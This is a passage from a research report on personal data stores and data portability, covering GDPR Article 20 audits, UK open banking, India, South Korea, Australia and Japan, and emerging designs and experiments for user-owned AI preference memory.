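Cookie banners ask people to make the same privacy decision again and again. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) varied the design of these banners in a field experiment. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the researchers hid some options behind extra clicks, many users switched to the options that were easier to reach. Many others dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. A survey showed that people were often confused about what the default was.

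Farronato and colleagues estimate that choosing once in the browser would benefit users more than even the best site-by-site banner, because it saves the time spent on repeated decisions. They estimate that the best such banner for users would display every option and treat no answer as acceptance. Privacy advocates may reasonably object to this second result, because the estimate of how much people gain or lose is based on their choices, which are a poor guide to their interests if they can't judge the risks.

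A data store could work like the browser setting, with one rule for many services. Whoever wrote the default rule would have a lot of influence, since many users would never change it. Sharing everything by default would probably lead to much more sharing than sharing nothing by default, even with the same kind of users.

### Stated interest and actual use

People often like the idea of a personal data store when researchers describe it to them. In a British survey of 2,169 people, which Theys and colleagues summarise, personal data stores were the most popular of eight ways of managing data. But respondents had only a written description, and choosing an option took no effort. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018) note that earlier research had found it difficult to learn how much people really value privacy by asking hypothetical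 questions.

Measured use has been much lower than this interest suggests. Even digi.me had only hundreds of thousands of users after seven years. The BBC developed trial applications for data stores, and users rated them well. The BBC chose not to put them into full service, so it is unknown how many people would have kept using them.

Older research on privacy tools gives a better idea of the gap between attitudes and habits because it compares both in the same people. Solove cites a 2005 study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags in which 62.5% of people who agreed that individuals should protect their privacy with technology never used encryption. Among people particularly concerned about card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9% used credit alerts. These figures are self-reported, and the tools of the time were often awkward. The results still suggest that builders of a personal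 data store should expect only a fraction of the people who approve of it to use it.

### Indifference or too much effort

Low use could mean that people don't care who has their data, or that they care but find a data store too much trouble for what it offers. The experiments contain evidence of both. Nearly all the MIT students gave away a friend's address before they were offered pizza, though they could have protected it just by typing a false one. When prices were equal, seven of the DVD buyers had no particular objection to revealing their income. These results suggest indifference, at least towards the data in question.

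Other results are hard to explain by indifference alone. About a third of the women who chose freely between gift cards gave up $2 for anonymity, and Tsai's shoppers paid more for privacy when a search engine compared sites' policies for them. Some of the MIT students chose a wallet because of its position in a list, which suggests their preferences were too weak to outweigh a small inconvenience.

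If indifference is the main reason for low use, an easier store that offers only control will gain few users. It would need to offer something else, such as a faster job application. Payment could also attract people, as it did for AllAdvantage, but they would have little reason to stay once the payments stopped. If effort is the main reason, a store could gain users without anyone becoming more concerned about privacy. It might come with a new phone, add data automatically and have cautious default settings that most people never need to change.

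A field test could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give one group a store that already contained their records and worked with services they used, and another group the same store empty. If few people in either group still used it after six months, effort would be a poor explanation. If only the people with empty stores had given up, making the store easier to fill would be worth the money. Kaiser's online health record, which came already filled, is weak evidence that effort matters. Most registered patients kept using it, but they may have come back mainly for its other services.

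## What happened where the law gave people their data

Unlike Kaiser's online record, most personal data stores start empty, and the companies that hold users' records have little reason to hand them over. Several governments have tried to change this by law. Some gave people a right to a copy of their data and left the details to the companies. Others set a technical format and required banks to send data through a working connection whenever a customer approved it.

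### What Article 20 covers

Article 20 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to receive the personal data they have "provided" to an organisation and to pass it to another. The organisation must supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", normally within a month and free of charge. The right covers only data that the organisation processes automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. It does not cover data that a public body needs for its official tasks.

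*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes an imaginary user, Sofia, who wants to switch fitness apps. Her height, weight and meals are provided data; the heart rate, sleep and running routes her watch recorded are observed data; and the app's score for how ready she was to train is inferred data.

Sofia certainly has a right to her height, weight and meal data. Whether she has a right to her heart rate data depends on how broadly one reads the word "provided" in the law. Wong and Henderson explain in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (2019) that European regulators read it to include data that a service gathers while someone uses it. That reading would also cover Joan's purchase list. But the regulators' guidance is not binding law, and a narrower reading would limit the right to what people knowingly submitted.

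Under either reading, the company does not have to transfer the training score. The usual justification is that an inference is partly the company's own work. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* adds that inferred data is worth more than raw data and costs more to produce, so a company that had to give it away might invest less in producing it. Excluding inferred data does less harm when people can transfer observed data, because a new music service that receives someone's listening history can work out her tastes. If she can bring only the playlists she made, the service has much less information to infer them from. The separate right of access in Article 15 can cover inferred data, but it does not require the company to provide it in a format that another service can use.

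Article 20 also lets Sofia have her data sent straight to the new app, but only "where technically feasible". The regulation doesn't require companies to make their systems compatible, so a company that has never built a connection can truthfully say that a direct transfer isn't feasible. The regulation also doesn't require the new app to accept her data.

### Filing real requests

Wong and Henderson tested the right in its first three months. Wong used a small program to email requests to 230 organisations that held data about her. By late August 2018, 172 of them, or 75%, had completed the request, although 32 said they had nothing beyond her email address and their correspondence with her. Only 141 finished within a month, and the median wait was 19 days. Of the 58 that did not complete the request, 33 never replied and 25 stopped replying after an initial response.

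Most of the files were spreadsheets or simple tables, which other software can usually read. Others were nearly useless for moving to a new service. A bank printed its tables and sent scans of the paper, and a beauty company sent scanned screenshots of its own software. One organisation included other people's personal data by mistake. Four organisations said this was their first portability request, so inexperience may explain some of the confusion.

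After two years of practice, services answered requests faster but not much better. For *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues sent requests to 182 online services in 2020, including the most popular sites in Germany. The median wait fell to four days, but the share that sent any data in time was 74%, almost the same as in 2018. Only 52 services (29%) met all the requirements, which were to send all the data the user had provided, on time and in a suitable format. Thirty-one services sent the data without checking who was asking for it, which is convenient for the customer but also lets a thief with access to her email get her data.

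The audit also found that the more popular services tended to export more data, including observed data. Economic theory predicts the opposite, because a dominant company can make it harder for customers to leave by releasing as little data as possible. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that these companies had little to fear as long as no infrastructure existed for moving the data directly to a rival.

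Rival services usually couldn't import the data people had obtained. Of 190 services studied, 146 had no way to import data, and only 13 could import data for all their main functions. None offered to import a file that another company had produced in response to a portability request. Smaller competitors had the most to gain from importing customers' data, but they offered fewer import options than the market leaders.

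Financial services were an exception on imports, with the highest share of full import options. Syrmoudis and colleagues think this is probably because a separate EU directive requires banks to help customers switch payment accounts. Yet more than 90% of the financial and legal services failed the Article 20 test, mostly because they used unsuitable formats. These firms seem to have done more when a law required a specific result than when it set out a general right and left the details to them.

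More time did not solve the problem. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) followed 129 services from 2020 to 2022.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that met all the requirements | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| Average wait for the data | 9.7 days | 9.5 days | 8.2 days |

Only 20 of the services met the requirements in all three years, and about half never did. Among 137 services tracked for data import, only three that lacked an import option added one. Weak enforcement probably contributed. As of November 2020, a public tracker of GDPR penalties listed no fine against an online service for breaking Article 20.

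### What people found in their downloads

Large companies now answer data requests quickly. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) records requests to seven services, including Amazon, Apple and Google. All seven supplied the data within a week, and Microsoft took less than five minutes, although finding and completing the request took up to ten steps. It is harder for people to understand the data than to get it.

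In *Data Subjects’ Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access* (2024), Borem, Pan and colleagues asked 33 people to download their data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. Before opening the files, the participants wrote down questions they hoped the data would answer. They then explored the files on a website the researchers had built, because most people don't know how to open some of the formats these companies use. The researchers had planned to include Twitter, but its data arrived too late or not at all.

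People who wanted to know whether a company kept a certain record, such as their location, mostly found out. But none of the five participants who asked for totals, such as the hours they had spent on Facebook, got an answer. The files contained raw records but no summaries. A typical Google download had 21 files and 118 different field names. For every company except Google, participants labeled what they found "confusing" more often than they used any other label.

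Some participants enjoyed searching their data, especially when an old record brought back a memory. Others were shocked by how much the company had kept, or by finding data they thought they had deleted. Many wanted to erase some of their data afterwards. The download therefore worked reasonably well as a way to see what a company held. Borem and colleagues did not test whether anyone could use the files in another service, and they paid their participants, who were mostly young.

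*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compares downloads from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and also finds that unreliable files can mislead people about what a platform does with their data. A personal data store that relied on such files would contain the same errors.

### Why so few people used the right

*Two years of GDPR* (2020), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, found "little sign" of people exercising the right to portability. *The Right to Data Portability* (2021), by Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues, found that consumers had barely heard of it. However, in a 2019 survey that Syrmoudis and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who said they had used it ranged from 6% to 19% across EU countries. Some of them may have been thinking of a different right. Even some companies confused the rights, since 20 of the 135 services that sent data in the 2020 audit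 treated the portability request as an ordinary access request.

Low awareness may result from the right's limited usefulness. In *Piggybacking data*, an interview published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, the psychologist Susanne Mayr points out that portability matters only to someone who wants to change services. A person who does want to change gets a file that the new service probably can't import, a problem that telling more people about Article 20 would not have solved. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) predicts that most people won't bother with downloads, especially when they can't be sure of getting anything useful in return.

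Some companies have built connections voluntarily. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Data Transfer Project, which converts data between companies' formats so that, for example, a playlist can move from one music service to another. Its first full version appeared only in March 2023, with few participants. The Data Transfer Initiative, the non-profit that now runs it, reports progress in *A midstride check-in on DTI*, including a way for small companies to take part without running the software themselves. But its chief technology officer, in a talk with Borem called *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, still listed poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services among the barriers to moving data (Borem and Dusseault, 2026).

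The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than Article 20, but only for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must provide "continuous" and "real-time" access to a user's data (*Designing Value-Based Platforms*, 2026), so an app the user has authorised can keep receiving new records instead of a single file that soon goes out of date. But the law sets no common format, and developers need the gatekeeper's approval before they can connect. *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), by MyData, an association that campaigns for people's control of their data, reports that developers struggled to get through these checks and warns that the European Commission may have to step in. Some vetting is reasonable, since a fraudulent app could collect a person's entire search history, but a gatekeeper also has a reason to make the checks slow.

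### From midata to open banking

Britain tried a voluntary scheme before it compelled firms to release the same kind of data. The government launched midata in 2011 with 26 organisations, including banks and energy suppliers, that agreed in principle to give customers their own records electronically. In 2013 Parliament gave ministers the power to compel firms in banking, energy and mobile phones to do so, but the government held that power in reserve and kept negotiating.

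By 2015 the main banks offered a midata file containing a year of current account transactions. A customer could download it, upload it to the price comparison site Gocompare and see which account would have cost her least. Midata had a common format, cooperative banks and a service that accepted the file, all of which Article 20 lacks, but few people used it. The customer had to move the file herself, and the reward was advice on changing banks, which most people rarely do. She also had to repeat the process to get an up-to-date answer.

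The Competition and Markets Authority then ordered nine large banks to build standard connections and pay for a body to maintain the standards. The system, known as open banking, started in January 2018. A customer who wants a budgeting app to see her spending chooses her bank in the app, logs in on the bank's own page and approves the request. The bank then sends her transactions directly to the app and keeps sending new ones until the permission ends. The app's developer needs a licence from the financial regulator but does not need a contract with each bank and does not pay for the basic connection.

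Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standards, counted more than 15 million users in July 2025. That number is equal to over a quarter of British adults, but it includes small businesses and can count a person twice if they use two services. Many users use open banking to make payments rather than share data. Customers made about 31 million open banking payments in March 2025, for example to pay off a credit card or a tax bill, and a payment needs almost none of the person's financial history.

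Even after a generous allowance for double counting and payments, open banking has reached far more people than any personal data store in Britain. Most of its users were applying for a loan or connecting their accounting software, and probably never thought they were exercising a data right.

### India, South Korea and Australia

India's Account Aggregator system began operating in September 2021 under rules from the central bank. An account aggregator is a licensed company that carries a customer's consent and encrypted data between financial firms. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of bank statements. The aggregator's app shows her which records the lender wants, why, and for how long. If she agrees, her bank sends the statements through the aggregator, which cannot read them and is not allowed to store them. Previously she might have had to print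 the statements or email them to the lender.

Since 2023, a regulated firm that joins to receive data must also supply the data it holds, though not every bank is unconditionally required to join. This addresses the cold-start problem, because a bank that wants other banks' records to assess its borrowers has to share its own. The lender usually pays the aggregator, and can afford to because the statements help it decide whether to lend.

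India's finance ministry reported that about 112 million people had linked accounts by September 2025. Officials also cite more than 2 billion accounts that are ready for sharing, but that figure describes the system's capacity. The 112 million is the better measure of uptake, though it may include people who linked an account for a single loan and never used the system again.

South Korea requires banks, card companies, insurers and other financial firms to send a customer's data to a licensed service when she requests it. The scheme, called MyData, made standard connections compulsory in January 2022. The typical product is an app that shows a person's accounts, cards, loans and insurance together. It is free to the user, and the service pays the data holders for regular updates. In 2025 the country began to extend the right to cover health and telecommunications data.

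South Korea's financial regulator counted about 118 million subscriptions by February 2024, in a country of about 52 million people. The total adds up the subscribers of each service, so a person with three apps counts three times. An average of more than two subscriptions per resident still implies very wide use, but it doesn't measure how many people still opened the apps.

Australia's Consumer Data Right is the most instructive case because it attracted few users even though companies had to supply data in a fixed format. It started in July 2020 with the four largest banks and later added smaller banks and energy companies. A report for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, after the industry had spent about A$1.5 billion. The banks had paid for the system and wanted lighter obligations, so they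 had a reason to publicise low use, but even ten times the reported share would be only about 3%.

Several features of the Australian scheme may explain the difference. Companies found accreditation expensive, and customers could use the system to share data but not to make payments. Companies could also keep using screen scraping, in which a customer gives an app her bank password and the app logs in as her. Scraping is less safe, but it already worked and didn't require accreditation. South Korea barred its MyData companies from scraping when the new connections started, so apps with millions of users had to move them to those connections.

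### Certification without compulsory supply

Japan focused on building trust in the companies that handle personal data. In 2018 the government published guidelines for "information banks", which manage a person's data under a contract and pass it to other companies according to her instructions. In return, she might receive a discount, shopping points or a more relevant offer. Information banks are almost exactly the infomediary that Lumeria had planned twenty years earlier, with the addition of official guidelines and a certificate from an industry body.

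The first information bank certificates, in June 2019, went to Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Bank and a marketing company for services they had not yet launched. Only a few companies followed, and information banks never became a common way for people in Japan to manage their data. A certificate may have reassured customers, but it didn't oblige any shop or hospital to send customers' records to an information bank. A lack of familiar brands doesn't fully explain the result, since one of the first certified companies was an established bank.

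The EU tried something similar with the Data Governance Act. Since 2023, data intermediaries have had to notify a public authority and keep the service separate from any other business, and they can use an official label. By 2025 the Commission's register listed a few dozen at most, and many of them served companies rather than individuals. The ban on profiting from the data, which Heidhues and colleagues criticise, made the business less attractive. But Japan's information banks could earn money from the companies that received data, and they did not do well either. In both places, certification addressed customers' distrust but did not help intermediaries find data or buyers.

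### The EU rules in 2026

The Digital Omnibus would relax the rules for intermediaries and make their registration voluntary. It is part of a wider attempt to simplify EU law on data, privacy and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the promoters of this attempt expect it to save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029. The Commission's proposal did not rewrite Article 20, so it would leave the "technically feasible" condition in place.

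However, the Commission's package could weaken the right of access by letting companies refuse, or charge for, requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to get evidence about their employer and defend their rights as employees. The files were useful to them even though no other service could import them. The right of access alone seems more successful as a way to hold companies to account than as a way to switch services.

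None of this was law by late October 2026. EU member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. That may take a while, because a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's own talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish employers' group.

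The package also revives P3P's idea of letting people set their privacy choices once, in software such as a browser, but this time the Commission wants to require websites to respect them. The member states seem less enthusiastic, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up their position as wanting fewer cookie banners, but not too few.

The EU has already decided to require data connections in health. The European Health Data Space entered into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages over several years. It will require electronic record systems to support a common exchange format, which Google Health and HealthVault never had. It is too early to know whether patients will use the Health Data Space.

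### The schemes compared

The figures in the last column count different things, so they show only rough differences in scale.

| Scheme | Who must supply data | Who pays | Fixed format | What users get at once | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, EU | Organisations relying on consent or a contract | The organisation | No | A file | 6–19% by country said they had used it, 2019 |
| midata, UK | Nobody | Participating firms | Yes, for bank accounts | Advice on changing banks | Low |
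| Digital Markets Act, EU | Gatekeepers | Gatekeepers | No | Depends on approved apps | — |
| Open banking, UK | Nine large banks, under the 2017 order | The nine banks | Yes | Budgeting, credit checks, payments | Over 15 million users, July 2025 |
| Account Aggregator, India | Regulated firms that join to receive data | Mostly lenders and other recipients | Yes | A quicker loan application | About 112 million people, September 2025 |
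| MyData, South Korea | Financial firms | Services, for regular updates | Yes | All accounts in one app | About 118 million subscriptions, February 2024 |
| Consumer Data Right, Australia | Banks and energy companies | Mostly the data holders | Yes | Budgeting and loan services | 0.31% of bank customers, end of 2023 |
| Information banks, Japan | Nobody | Mostly recipients of data | No | Points, discounts or offers | Few certified companies |
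| Data intermediaries, EU | Nobody | Varies | No | Varies | A few dozen registered at most, 2025 |

All three widely used schemes had a fixed format and provided data from many firms at once. They also gave people a result within minutes, such as a loan decision or a view of all their accounts. Australia's scheme shows that a fixed format and compulsory data sharing are not enough when good services are scarce. The midata scheme suggests that a fixed format achieves little if customers have to transfer the file themselves.

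### Directing data without holding it

In these widely used schemes, people control where their data goes but rarely hold it themselves. A British customer can tell her bank to send her transactions to an app, but she has no archive of her own. India's aggregators are not allowed to store the data that passes through them. In South Korea, the app shows the user all her accounts in one place, usually from a copy that the app company keeps.

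This arrangement spares people much of the work that put them off data stores, but the customer still depends on the bank to hold the data and on the law to require the connection. Withdrawing permission does not bring back data an app has already received, as with Joan's furniture shop.

*Data Portability Revisited*, by Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, argues that this kind of portability is too modest. It says European law still serves service providers more than individuals, and that people should be able to gather all their data in a secure space they control. AI programs could then draw on years of records from many companies. One co-author co-founded Prifina, which builds such spaces, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The paper is right that letting people direct where their data goes leaves companies with most of the power. But the schemes that reached tens of millions of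 people did not ask them to look after a store, and the paper needs to explain why people would now want that extra responsibility.

High uptake in lending is also weak evidence that people feel in control. Peppet described a pressure to disclose, and faster access to bank records can add to it. Some borrowers may have agreed to share their records because they needed the money.

### Could something else explain the difference?

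Market structure may explain why people used open banking more than Article 20. Nine banks served most British customers, so an app could reach most of them by connecting to nine systems. Article 20 covers millions of organisations of every size, and no app could connect to them all. Concentration surely made open banking easier to build, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Australian banking is also highly concentrated and few customers used Australia's data-sharing scheme.

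State support may have mattered more. India's central bank designed the rules, its large public-sector banks joined, and the government had already promoted digital identity and instant payments. Britain's regulator made the banks finance a permanent body that could fix faulty connections, whereas Article 20 came with no such body. But Japan's government also promoted its information banks, and Australia's government backed the Consumer Data Right with legislation and money. State support helps little if companies have no data to work with or customers have no reason to sign up.

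Some of the growth may also have come from people who already used budgeting apps. Many of these apps in Britain and South Korea relied on screen scraping before the new laws. When they switched to the official connections, their existing customers became open banking or MyData users. This suggests the schemes mostly met an existing demand more safely, rather than revealing a new one. It also helps explain the low uptake in Australia, where apps could keep using screen scraping.

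Financial data is also unusual in that a single applicant's records can be worth paying for, as in the mortgage example. Few streaming services or furniture shops would get as much value from one person's data, so compulsory connections in those industries might work perfectly and still attract little use.

The change from midata to open banking is the best available test of whether a direct connection works better than a file customers transfer themselves, because the country, the main banks and the type of data stayed the same. The test is imperfect because open banking also added payments, smartphones became more common, and there were more financial apps by 2018 than in 2015. A fairer test would have kept the midata file available alongside the new connections, with the same apps accepting both, so that researchers could count how many customers still chose the file.

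## Designs for user-owned AI preferences and tests of their value

In open banking, a bank and an app can exchange records because both built their software to use the same format. A preference record may need much less preparation because a language model can read it as ordinary text. Someone still has to store the record, choose which parts to send and keep it up to date, and the proposals differ on who should do this.

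### How a preference reaches a model

A language model does not carry Joan's preferences from one conversation to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the text it processes before producing a reply. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles this text and supplies the model's tools and permissions. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, and notes that personal data has always been somewhat separate from the model. One company's harness could therefore load Joan's record today, and another company's could load the same record tomorrow.

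Stanford HAI's report on the Human Context Protocol (HCP) lays out such a path. Take Joan's dinner for six as an example.

1. A memory store already holds her preferences as short, readable entries. Each has a date, a source, a category and a confidence level, so the software can tell what Joan said from what a model guessed.
2. The assistant's harness requests her food and shopping preferences and presents a token, a digital pass that shows what she has allowed. A policy service checks the token, and would refuse a request for her medical notes.
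3. A program called a context router picks the entries that matter for a dinner. It leaves out her writing style, even if the assistant has permission to read it.
4. The harness adds the chosen entries to the context window, next to Joan's request.
5. Joan mentions that she has stopped eating eggs. The assistant sends this back as a new entry, and the store's software checks it against older ones and logs the change.

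After the fourth step, the model might read:

```
What you know about this user:
- Vegetarian. Allergic to hazelnuts.
- Ask before any purchase above 40 euros.
- Don't bring up weight or calories.
```

Request:
Plan a dinner for six and order the ingredients.
```

*MAPLE* (2026), a design for assistants with separate components for memory and personalisation, uses a similar template, with headings for facts, preferences and recent conversations. No programmer has to connect a "diet" field in Joan's store to a "diet" field in a menu planner, as ordinary shop software would have required to use the same information.

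Choosing the right entries is harder than inserting them. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave several memory systems the same facts about a person and compared the ten facts each retrieved for the same question. In 35.9% of the comparisons, the two systems retrieved no fact in common. If a router misses the hazelnut allergy, the model may suggest a praline dessert even though the record is correct. If the record is very short, the harness can avoid this by sending all of it, but that exposes the whole record to every assistant.

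Entries also go out of date. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* imagines an agent that submits an old medical record, causing someone to lose their benefits. Stanford HAI lists upkeep and manual data entry among the problems of earlier data stores. Its design keeps a user's own statements separate from a model's inferences and lets the user correct both, so that a week of takeaway orders isn't recorded as a lasting preference.

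Real products don't follow this path so neatly, because the large AI companies sell the model and the harness as one service. The Data Transfer Initiative says it is unclear where an agent's personal data is kept. Chat histories are fairly easy to locate, but the other information that customises an agent may be spread across memory, files and settings.

### What MCP supplies and leaves out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives the harness a standard way to reach a store. *Whose Is This?* (2026) describes MCP's three parts: a host, such as the chat application Joan uses; a client, which handles communication; and a server, which provides access to something outside. The server can offer tools the model calls, resources it reads and prompts it reuses. In that study, which tries to infer who owns a household object, the server condenses a long log of who used what into a few statistics before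 any of it reaches the model. A preference server could likewise send three relevant lines instead of Joan's whole record.

New America compares MCP to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. Just as a shared plug does not determine what travels through the cable, MCP does not define what counts as a preference, how long it stays valid or what an assistant may do with it after receiving it.

MCP also reaches only the data that a service exposes through its programming interface, as an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out. If a music service exposes Joan's playlists but not her listening history, her assistant gets only the playlists. The article calls for guaranteed access to users' data on major platforms, portable memory and limits on how AI services use the data, with open banking as its example. MCP makes connections cheaper to build, but it may still take a law to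 make companies offer them.

### Who stores the record and who decides

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* (HCP) describes a server that sits between AI assistants and the software that manages the user's memory. The server gives the model one tool that describes how the user's preferences are organised, one that searches them and one that updates them. A user could replace the assistant or the memory software without replacing the other. In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues want the preferences kept in plain language, with limited sharing and permissions that the user can revoke. Loyal Agents, a collaboration between the Stanford lab and Consumer Reports, lists an open-source demonstration, but the lab says a reference implementation, which other developers could copy, is still an aim.

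Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, built a browser extension that automatically records the pages a person visits and software that turns these records into three levels of detail. The most revealing level is a browsing history with summaries, the second is a set of keywords, and the third is a selection from a fixed list of categories. If Joan had read about an allergy clinic, the history would show the page and the keywords might include the clinic's name, but the categories could show only a general interest such as health. She would choose which level each outside agent received.

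In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider even an editable profile too static. They propose a "user-controlled intent layer" that would also hold temporary wishes, trade-offs and limits on what an assistant may do. Joan might want no distressing films this week, or a quiet hotel near a conference instead of a photogenic one. The layer would combine plain sentences, structured fields for dates and permissions, and numerical representations for searching. This is a position paper, and its hardest question, whether an assistant should follow Joan's request for healthier meals or her habit of ordering pizza, is still open.

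User-governed personalisation does not require a dedicated data store. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, people download their data from companies such as Amazon and Google and let an AI agent work on the files, so the companies only have to supply the download. However, an agent that runs on a cloud model passes the combined data to an AI provider, which could then learn more about the user than any of the original companies knew. The paper acknowledges that this is a real obstacle and predicts that models on people's own devices will remove it.

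### Formats for moving memory

Other projects define a format for transferring memory and leave storage to someone else. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format for exported conversations that includes the messages, their context and information such as dates. A second assistant could then read Joan's old chats as if they were its own. The format does not depend on MCP. The initiative also vets companies through a Trust Registry, which it is extending to transfers between AI services.

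*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) defines a file for the shorter memories that assistants distil from conversations. Each memory has a type, such as "preference" or "goal", and a record of the platform it came from. It can also show whether the user stated it or a model inferred it. If a user retracts a memory, a service that imports the update must mark it as retracted and not delete it. The rule is meant to let people check and undo changes, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the information gone. A PAM file can also list which agents may read a memory, but the file cannot stop a company from ignoring the list.

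| Design | Who stores the data | Who decides what to share | What remains unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Context Protocol | Any compatible memory software, ideally on the user's device | The user sets permissions and a router picks entries | Common standards, a reference implementation and real pilots |
| Puda | Software in a place the user controls | The user picks one of three levels of detail | Access control, and processing entirely on the user's side |
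| Intent layer | Not settled | The user, through stated rules | The whole system |
| User-governed agents | The user's own computer | The user chooses which files the agent reads | Easy exports and strong enough local models |
| AI conversation schema | The services at each end | The user requests a transfer | Vetting for transfers between AI services |
| Portable AI Memory | Any database | Permissions listed in the file | A way to enforce those permissions |

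The formats are the least ambitious of these designs and probably the easiest to adopt, because an AI company can support an export without giving up its own memory of the user. They would make it easier for Joan to leave an assistant. To use several assistants at once, she would need either to use one of the shared stores or to keep moving files from one assistant to another.

### How much detail an assistant needs

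Maeda and colleagues tested how much personalisation users give up by sharing less. Eight people in Japan played 20 fictional characters and browsed the web as those characters would, producing a history of 50 to 110 pages for each. A travel agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then planned trips using different amounts of this information. The same model scored the plans from 1 to 5 on fit with the character's tastes, novelty and how well they justified their suggestions.

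| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the character | 2.28 |
| Name, age, date of birth, gender and address | 3.30 |
| The same details and the finest set of categories | 4.20 |
| The same details and the best set of keywords | 4.27 |
| The same details and the full browsing history | 4.32 |

The paper's main result is that the categories achieved 97.2% of the full history's score. That percentage overstates the categories' value, because a plan based on no personal data achieves 53% by the same measure. A fairer baseline is a plan based on the basic details that most websites already have. The full history added 1.02 points to that plan's score and the categories added 0.90, or about 88% as much. This is still a good result, given that the categories cannot reveal the name of a clinic.

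The history was clearly better in one respect, helping the agent justify its suggestions, where it scored 4.69 against 4.42 for the categories. Keywords did slightly better than the history at producing something new, perhaps because an agent with less detail is less likely to repeat what the person has already looked at.

The scores are only moderately reliable. When eight people rated plans in a preliminary check, the correlation between their average and the model's score was about 0.5. The characters' tastes were also simple, since each had a few assigned interests and three half-hour browsing sessions. A category such as "golf" may describe an invented golfer much better than it does a real person. The prototype also kept the detailed history private only from the travel agent, because it sent that history to another company's cloud model to produce the categories.

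Gulaya tried a much harder form of compression, using the autobiographies of 14 people from Saint Augustine to the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. He used half of each book to produce a "Behavioral Specification", a document of about 5,000 words on how the person tended to reason and react. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted what the person did in situations from the other half. Five AI judges scored its answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the book.

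For the nine people the model had the least prior information about, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 points compared with providing no information. Half the book raised it by 0.91. The specification gave about 75% of that benefit with an average of one twenty-fifth of the text. For the shortest book, by the English writer Philip Gilbert Hamerton, the specification did better than the text it came from.

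Gulaya builds the product he tested, but his study included a useful check. The right person's specification raised scores by 0.35 points, and a randomly assigned specification from someone else raised them by 0.15. More than 40% of the gain therefore did not depend on having the right person's specification. Some of it may have come from the model refusing less often. A refusal scored 1 and a wrong prediction about the right person scored 2, so a model could gain a point by guessing instead of refusing.

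Short profiles can be good enough for suggestions, but they lose some detail, and how much probably depends on how someone chose what to keep. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write profiles using a matching test. A judge model uses a person's profile to pick out their later activity from other people's, then uses the activity to pick out their profile from other people's. A vague profile, such as "enjoys good food", would fail because it fits nearly everyone.

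### Data from more than one company

"LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization" tested whether adding more data sources improves personalization. Fifteen participants let an AI agent read their exported data on their own computers. In the first task, the agent used a year of a person's Amazon activity to rank a list that mixed the items they bought over the next three months with 40 others. The agent's top five included at least one actual purchase in 86.6% of cases with Amazon data alone, and in 90.0% with data from Google Search, Google Shopping and YouTube added.

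The gain was larger for video recommendations. Participants watched videos without knowing what data the agent had used to choose them. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos chosen using YouTube data alone and 61.6% of those chosen using Google searches, Amazon orders and posts on X as well. Most of the improvement came from videos outside a person's known interests on YouTube, where the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. For familiar interests, it rose only from 61.5% to 64.6%.

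This supports the idea that people can gain by combining records that companies keep apart. But the experiment compared the agent with the same kind of agent using one company's data, not with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommendation system, which also learns from millions of other customers. So it does not show that a user with an agent can beat the platform. The agent with more sources also had more data overall, and the paper says future tests will need to separate the two effects.

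### Memory written by one model and read by another

A user-owned record is useful only if it still works after a change of assistant. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model turned 48 invented histories into notes, then answered 160 questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training. Goyal and Ray measure how much performance survives the change like this:

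```
                        score with inherited notes − chance
retained performance = -------------------------------------
                           score with own notes − chance
```

If a model scores 60% with its own notes and 48% with inherited ones, and chance is zero, it retains 0.8 of its performance.

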